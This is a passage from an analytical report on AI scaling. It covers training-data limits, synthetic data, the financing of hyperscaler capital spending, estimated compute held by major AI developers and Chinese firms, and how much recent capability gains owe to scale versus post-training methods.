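tokens of new text. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes about 10.6 times. No amount of repetition can be worth more than 16.4 times. Because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, a developer can't multiply it by these factors again.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. The best-known objection to it is that it can cause *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each generation of a model learns only from the output of the one before, rare patterns disappear and errors build up. But the damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding synthetic text to the human text, rather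 than replacing it, prevented the collapse. Model collapse is therefore a small risk for developers who keep their human text.

Having a model rewrite human text makes that text go further but does not replace it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tested this kind of rewriting in *Kimi K2* (2025). Training for ten passes over the original passages gave a score of 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. The rewrites contained no new facts, but varied wording seems to help a model learn the fact instead of memorising the sentence. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues found that on large datasets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training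 on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text in another way, because it needs only tasks and a reliable grader. A program can check proofs and run code, and a model can even invent the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write and solve coding problems, and checked the answers by running the code. The model did better on coding and maths than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people, though it had already been pretrained on human text. Good graders are much harder to build for tasks such as running a business or writing a good novel, so a lack of graders, rather than a lack of text, limits training on those tasks.

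A shortage of data seems more likely to make scaling less efficient than to stop it at a fixed date. Two more years of growth would test this, since no public experiment has used anywhere near 300 trillion tokens in a single run.

### Paying for it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reported. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect $720–740 billion in capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

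| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is the money a business brings in minus its capital spending, so a negative figure means the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. AI is not the only cause, since Google also paid a $5.2 billion fine and built up a stock of chips to sell. But capital spending at these four companies and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%, according to Epoch AI. All five were still profitable in mid-2026, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center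 over its lifetime.

To fill the gap, Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. By October, the year's borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), an account of the US Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. The Federal Reserve also found that seven companies had $3 trillion of long-term AI commitments that do not count as debt, including leases, contracts and guarantees, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026).

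Frontier developers have smaller businesses to borrow against, so they rely on their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company created to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and then covers most of what is still owed on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, is repaid last, and pays 8.5%. Five separate projects borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centers, and Google promised to cover part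 of the losses if the tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stopped paying rent.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The deals show that lenders will finance sites long before the revenue exists, but they also depend on Broadcom and Google, which profit when developers use more TPUs. The Federal Reserve calls similar arrangements among chip designers, cloud companies and their customers "circular financing" and warns that the companies may be more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If one large developer missed its payments, lenders might demand much higher interest from all of them, and financing could become the limit within months.

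### Will the returns cover the cost?

Sceptics point to the gap between spending and revenue. Dubach wrote in *AI Capex Arms Race* (spring 2026) that direct AI revenue covered only about 15% of AI capital spending. He cited a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year and had roughly $50–100 billion. Chips also lose value quickly. Google expects its servers to last six years, but if performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, as it has since 2023, a dollar will buy 11 times as much performance by the end of that time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers must also order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. A company that buys too much is left paying for idle chips.

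The opposing case rests on rapid revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Together with OpenAI's $25 billion in February, that already put the two companies' combined revenue in the middle of Dubach's range for the whole industry. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

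Amazon, Google and Microsoft expect to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If 65% goes on equipment that lasts six years, as at Google, and the rest on buildings that last twenty, depreciation on that one year's investment would be roughly $75 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at their three cloud businesses was running about $157 billion a year higher than a year earlier. This looks like enough to cover the depreciation, but the extra revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and interest, and some of it comes from ordinary cloud services or from AI developers who are themselves spending investors' money.

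The cost of building also rises each year. Moody's expects six companies, the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026). The investment can pay for itself only if revenue keeps growing at about its present pace for several more years, and investors have become less willing to assume that it will. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after it reported its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The rating agency S&P expects free cash flow at six of the largest companies to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Jones (2026) reported in October, in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, that S&P also suspects the biggest technology companies have more AI-linked liabilities than they have disclosed, but that its top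 analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings.

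## Which developers pursue it, and how much compute does each have?

At the end of 2025, Google owned AI chips with the computing power of about 5 million H100s, more than any other company. OpenAI owned almost none, but it probably had slightly more compute available than Google DeepMind, because Google rented out some of its chips and used others for search and advertising.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers use across research, training and inference. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

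| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The top two developers are about equally likely to have had the most compute. OpenAI was almost certainly well ahead of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. All five at least tripled their compute in a year, and Anthropic's grew more than fivefold.

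Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but installation takes months, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Much of the rest went to recommender systems, image and video models, smaller developers and open-weight models.

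OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a combined share of 20% would grow to more than 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

### How outsiders estimate a developer's compute

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the number from whatever each company has revealed. For OpenAI, it used the company's reported electricity capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling when the company added them.

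The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. One megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or 690 H100e. It runs about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each equivalent to 2.53 H100s, for around 1,210 H100e. A 1.9-gigawatt fleet would therefore provide 1.3 million H100e if it were all H100s and 2.3 million if it were all GB200s. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figure covers only computing equipment or cooling as well. If it included cooling, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 into chips at typical rental prices and got 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

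The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main source is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to get the number wrong, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to allow for this and compared the result with known sites. One Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and another in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had around 200,000. With the other chips Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google, a total above 1 million H100e is plausible. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower total, since it paid cloud companies only about 42% as much as OpenAI did in 2025. But it may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip.

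Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's compute as a share of Google's fleet. It started with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumed that about 69% of it was installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives DeepMind 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e. DeepMind's range is the widest in the table because the 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork.

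The estimate for Meta works the same way, with about half of the company's running chips assigned to the lab and the rest to systems that choose posts and advertisements. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most reliable, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Memphis sites and satellite images show when new buildings start operating. The documentation now lists 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI instead of the 615,000 in the table.

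The comparison also depends on how Epoch AI counts the compute cloud companies use when they sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Epoch AI attributes this compute to Anthropic, which pays for it, but not to OpenAI, which doesn't. Including the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models might add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, so its lead may have been larger than the table shows.

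### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In 2025 it used roughly half of this compute for research and training and the other half to serve its users, about a billion people.

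OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying those resources by the same factor, and a developer that wants steady progress has to keep multiplying its compute.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, adding to its existing suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

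Its largest commitments are for sites that developers have yet to finish:

- In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. That is more than five times the capacity OpenAI was using everywhere at the end of 2025.
- Oracle will own the chips at a site in New Mexico that OpenAI will use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e there in the last quarter of 2028.
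- The cloud company TensorWave will supply 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. OpenAI's fleet had until then consisted almost entirely of Nvidia chips.

OpenAI once planned to build more of its own capacity, but Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described it as having turned from building to renting. Nvidia's support for the Ohio lease is a sign of how much chipmakers now do to secure customers. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so most of that capacity has to come from projects already under way.

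### Anthropic

Anthropic ended 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and has spent 2026 trying to close the gap. It told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its ability to build and run frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

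Until 2026 nearly all of that compute came from Amazon and Google. About half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, was Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and it spent years building software to assign work among them. This makes it less dependent on any one supplier, but its suppliers are still its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from the compute it orders. All three also hold stakes in Anthropic and buy its models.

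In May 2026, Anthropic began renting compute from another competitor, SpaceX. It agreed to take more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, the first of SpaceX's Memphis data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The deal covered the whole site, which holds about 280,000 H100e, and soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A year of payments at that rate is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all cloud compute in 2025.

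By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the updated prospectus, says Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic got chips that were already running instead of waiting years for a new site, but it accepted the risk that a company training rival models could take away a large part of its capacity within three months.

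Compute bought at short notice is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion for short-term capacity that cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The company spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, up from 48 cents the previous quarter.

The long contracts are much larger. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations on 10 November, most of them for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). It owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months from the end of September. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion of the total, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

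Some of the $900.9 billion may never be spent on chips. About $213.8 billion of the total reported a week earlier was for contracts that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting financing or a permit. Nearly all of that money would fall due after September 2027.

Anthropic also wants more control over its data centers. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic still leases the chips inside for its own use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

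Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, cites a projection from the trade newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's capacity will reach 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Other forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks that, with better chips, this would give them about four times as much compute as a year earlier. Multiplying the table's figures by four gives roughly 7 million H100e for OpenAI and nearly 5 million for Anthropic.

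### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has a cost advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its own data centers, so DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets an hour of H100-level computing for under $1, less than half the price of renting Nvidia chips.

Demis Hassabis, who leads the lab, said at an Axios event in December 2025 that developers must push scaling to the maximum. He expects scaling to be at least a key part of any system with human-level general intelligence, and perhaps all of it, though he suspects one or two further breakthroughs will be needed.

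DeepMind has to share Google's chips with some of its strongest competitors. Google expected slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Part of that compute serves companies that use DeepMind's Gemini models, but part goes to outside customers such as Anthropic. DeepMind can't train on the chips Anthropic rents, and Google profits from the arrangement through both the rent and its shares in Anthropic.

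Research spending gives some idea of DeepMind's scale. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a cost category that is mostly shared AI research and development. These costs were $16.8 billion in 2025, almost as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and rose to an annual rate of about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Since Google's computing is cheaper, DeepMind may well have had more compute for research than OpenAI, even if OpenAI had more in total.

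Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has run short of them. Starting in October 2026, it is renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta set up its current lab in 2025, after a year of spending heavily on compute but falling behind on models. It had announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its Llama 4 models, its largest disclosed cluster at the time. It trained the biggest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 chips and never released it. Meta then hired researchers from its competitors and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher."

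Compute per researcher can be high simply because the staff is small, so the promise does not specify a total. Meta also has a profitable alternative use for its chips. Its recommender systems, which choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, are now large AI models and support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to this core business. Analysts later estimated that the lab had around half of Meta's chips.

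Unlike the other large owners, Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025. It also rents capacity. Epoch AI lists agreements from 2025 worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google, $3 billion with the cloud company Nebius and reportedly $20 billion with Oracle. Little of this capacity was running by the end of that year, so it hardly affects the table. Meta signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026. Meta's largest project of its own is the Hyperion site in Louisiana.

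### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, built computing capacity faster than anyone else and now rents much of it to other developers. In July 2025, Elon Musk said its goal was 50 million H100e within five years, more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. At the end of 2025, it was using nearly all the capacity at its two Memphis sites. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, then began renting capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a startup that pays $150 million a month.

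SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while selling capacity there to others. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), it described this as using the same compute for two purposes. Selling capacity has become a large part of SpaceX's business. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

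SpaceX can charge high prices. The 110,000 chips Google rents are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, so Google is paying around $4.50 per H100e-hour, whereas large customers on long contracts paid roughly $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. If Anthropic pays the same rate as Google, its $3.1 billion a month will pay for more than 900,000 H100e. Including the other two customers, SpaceX would then be renting out almost 1.3 million of the roughly 1.8 million H100e that the two Colossus sites had in November 2026. By this rough calculation, SpaceXAI could be left with about 500,000 H100e if it adds no new chips, less than it had a year earlier.

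SpaceX plans to have nearly 1.44 million chips in operation by the end of 2026, along with a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them, according to Morales (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. If the 660,000 new chips are all Nvidia GB300s, they would add about 1.7 million H100e in a few months. Epoch AI forecasts much slower growth, with 1.8 million H100e at Colossus 2 by early 2027. Chips that SpaceX has bought but can't yet power may explain part of the difference.

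SpaceX has also acquired the coding company Cursor, whose staff now develop models with SpaceXAI. Epoch AI plans to count the two teams' compute together.

### Who owns the chips

Five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%. The other rows of the table combine these shares with the fleet estimates for Meta and SpaceX.

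| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | about 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 | about 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 | about 11% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 | just over 5% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | about 0.55 | about 3% |
| Everyone else | about 4 | about 20% |

Google has the most compute because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The other hyperscalers get most of their compute from Nvidia chips. Converting to H100e overstates the performance of some chips more than others, because it uses peak speed and ignores differences in memory and software. The conversion is most reliable for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed.

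Other published shares differ because they count different things. Epoch AI has also described the same trend more loosely, saying that the same five hyperscalers own "about two-thirds", up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The figure of about a third covers only Google and Meta, not the three cloud companies. All these figures include chips that buyers had paid for but not yet installed, while the estimates of what developers use include only working chips.

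Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest owners of AI compute but are not leading model developers. Both have divisions that train large models. Microsoft AI made MAI-Thinking-1, and Amazon makes the Nova family. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI judges the labs at Google and Meta to be much more advanced than these divisions and presumes that they use much more compute. But Epoch AI has no estimate of either division's compute, and companies this large could give their divisions a great deal. So far, Microsoft and Amazon have mattered more as suppliers. Both rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, so either could benefit from hyperscaling whichever of those two labs comes out ahead.

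### China

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. Anthropic alone was using roughly that much. China's share has fallen over time, and each of the largest American hyperscalers owns more than all Chinese companies combined.

Epoch AI's figure excludes chips smuggled into China and computing capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Smugglers brought an estimated 100,000 or more Nvidia chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, but smuggling on that scale would not close a gap of many millions of chips. It is harder to judge how much capacity Chinese developers rent abroad.

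During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Nvidia's official exports to China had paused after the United States tightened its controls, and in April 2026 the company was preparing to sell its more advanced H200 chip there. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's production is a serious constraint. The company makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

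Horinger has about 100,000 H100e, or 7% of Colossus 2's compute. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute for Grok 4, in under five months, compared with ten days for Colossus 2. A Chinese developer can therefore attempt a run of that size, but it has far less compute left over for experiments, second attempts and serving customers.

Chinese developers have mostly trained on much less. The formula C = 6ND gives these estimates for the pretraining of three well-known open-weight models:

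| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3, largest version (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

Grok 4 took at least 100 times as much as any of them, though its figure includes a great deal of reinforcement learning.

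The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek economised on compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses about one in eighteen of them for each token. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the usual 16-bit, and compressed the data the model keeps in memory while processing text. It trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips, and arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while data travelled between them. Pretraining took less than two months.

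American developers can copy the published methods behind these savings and apply them to far larger fleets of chips. The shortage also matters more once a model becomes popular, because inference then takes up chips all day. DeepSeek is moving some of its inference to domestic hardware. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), the company said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

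Epoch AI's estimates of compute use do not yet cover Chinese developers, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI (2026) says this is because it knows the American industry better, and it counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers in principle.

### Smaller entrants and state projects

Newcomers can enter by renting compute, but only at a modest scale. At the price Google pays, Reflection AI's $150 million a month buys about 46,000 H100 equivalents, less than 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

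Governments have larger budgets than most startups, but small ones by the standards of this field. The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). At Jensen Huang's figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, that budget would pay for less than one gigawatt across all seven sites, while OpenAI was using twice that at the end of 2025.

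## How much of recent progress comes from scale?

Between 2023 and 2026, developers multiplied their compute and their models became far more capable. The extra compute was not necessarily the cause, because researchers also found better network designs, chose training text more carefully and learned to get more out of reinforcement learning. How much compute and methods each contributed matters for risk. If capability depends mainly on compute, only a few companies can build the most dangerous models, and outsiders can keep track of them by counting chips. If it depends mainly on methods, a developer with far fewer chips can build similar models soon afterwards.

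People in this dispute often confuse whether the gains came from pretraining or later stages with whether they came from more compute or better use of it. A developer can improve pretraining without using more compute, and can also spend ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning, a later stage. Evidence that progress came from later stages therefore doesn't show that scale was unimportant.

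### Better models at almost the same loss

Frontier developers used to keep their pretraining losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as part of a proposal to use loss in shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

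GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. That probability rises to 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 45% at 0.8.

Most of that improvement is very recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yet the models improved a great deal, from 126 to 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, apart from the larger model GPT-4.5.

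Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and compared models with nearly the same loss but very different scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. The losses and AECI scores below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column shows Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
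|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | near-equal for the three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | near-equal | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | near-equal | 140 | 142 |

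Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI gained about 20 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and Anthropic gained about 10 in eight months. Epoch AI's scores are within about two points of Anthropic's for every model, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

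Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But unlike GPT-4o, o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the gain comes from extra compute at inference.

Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI has had trouble separating their effects. The top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI also looked for a speed-up in three other measures and found none in one of them, WeirdML V2, which gives the model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these.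 If so, part of the 2024 acceleration was specific to the kinds of task that developers trained for.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.) He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning, and accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Improvements that don't show up in the loss therefore made up about half of the total gain, with a range of 35% to 75%.

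This is probably the best public estimate of how progress divides between pretraining and everything after it, though Ivanov doubts how well it applies to closed models. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale, because the half that came with lower loss could reflect bigger training runs or cleaner data, and the other half could reflect better reinforcement learning or more of it.

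### Two expensive models

GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are the usual examples of large amounts of compute producing less than expected.

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a larger pretrained model, without the reasoning training it had given o1. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, OpenAI judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out internal code, because models had often been trained on public benchmark questions. GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o by that measure, with a loss 0.028 lower, and it scored about 10 points higher on the index.

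GPT-4.5 still looked weak when it came out, because o1 was already available and scored about five points higher. Two months later, o3 extended the lead. Reinforcement learning had made a model with GPT-4o's loss better than a much larger model without it. The extra pretraining was useful too, since the 10 points it added were well over half a year's progress for the whole field at the time, and it can be combined with reinforcement learning.

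Grok 4 is a harder case for believers in scale, because xAI increased reinforcement learning too. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP assumes that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, plus reinforcement learning that took between 10% and 100% as much compute again. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
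| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 145 |

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did slightly better with about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 could have used anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but even the high end is less than half of what Grok 4 used. Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, came within three points of Grok 4 with less than 1% of the compute.

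Grok 4 looks better against its predecessor. Grok 3 scores 139 on the index, so xAI gained more than 8 points in a few months, mostly by adding reinforcement learning. More compute did help xAI, but its rivals got more from each operation. Kimi K2 Thinking also shows that a lead gained through more compute can be brief when competitors' methods are improving.

### Pretraining improves again

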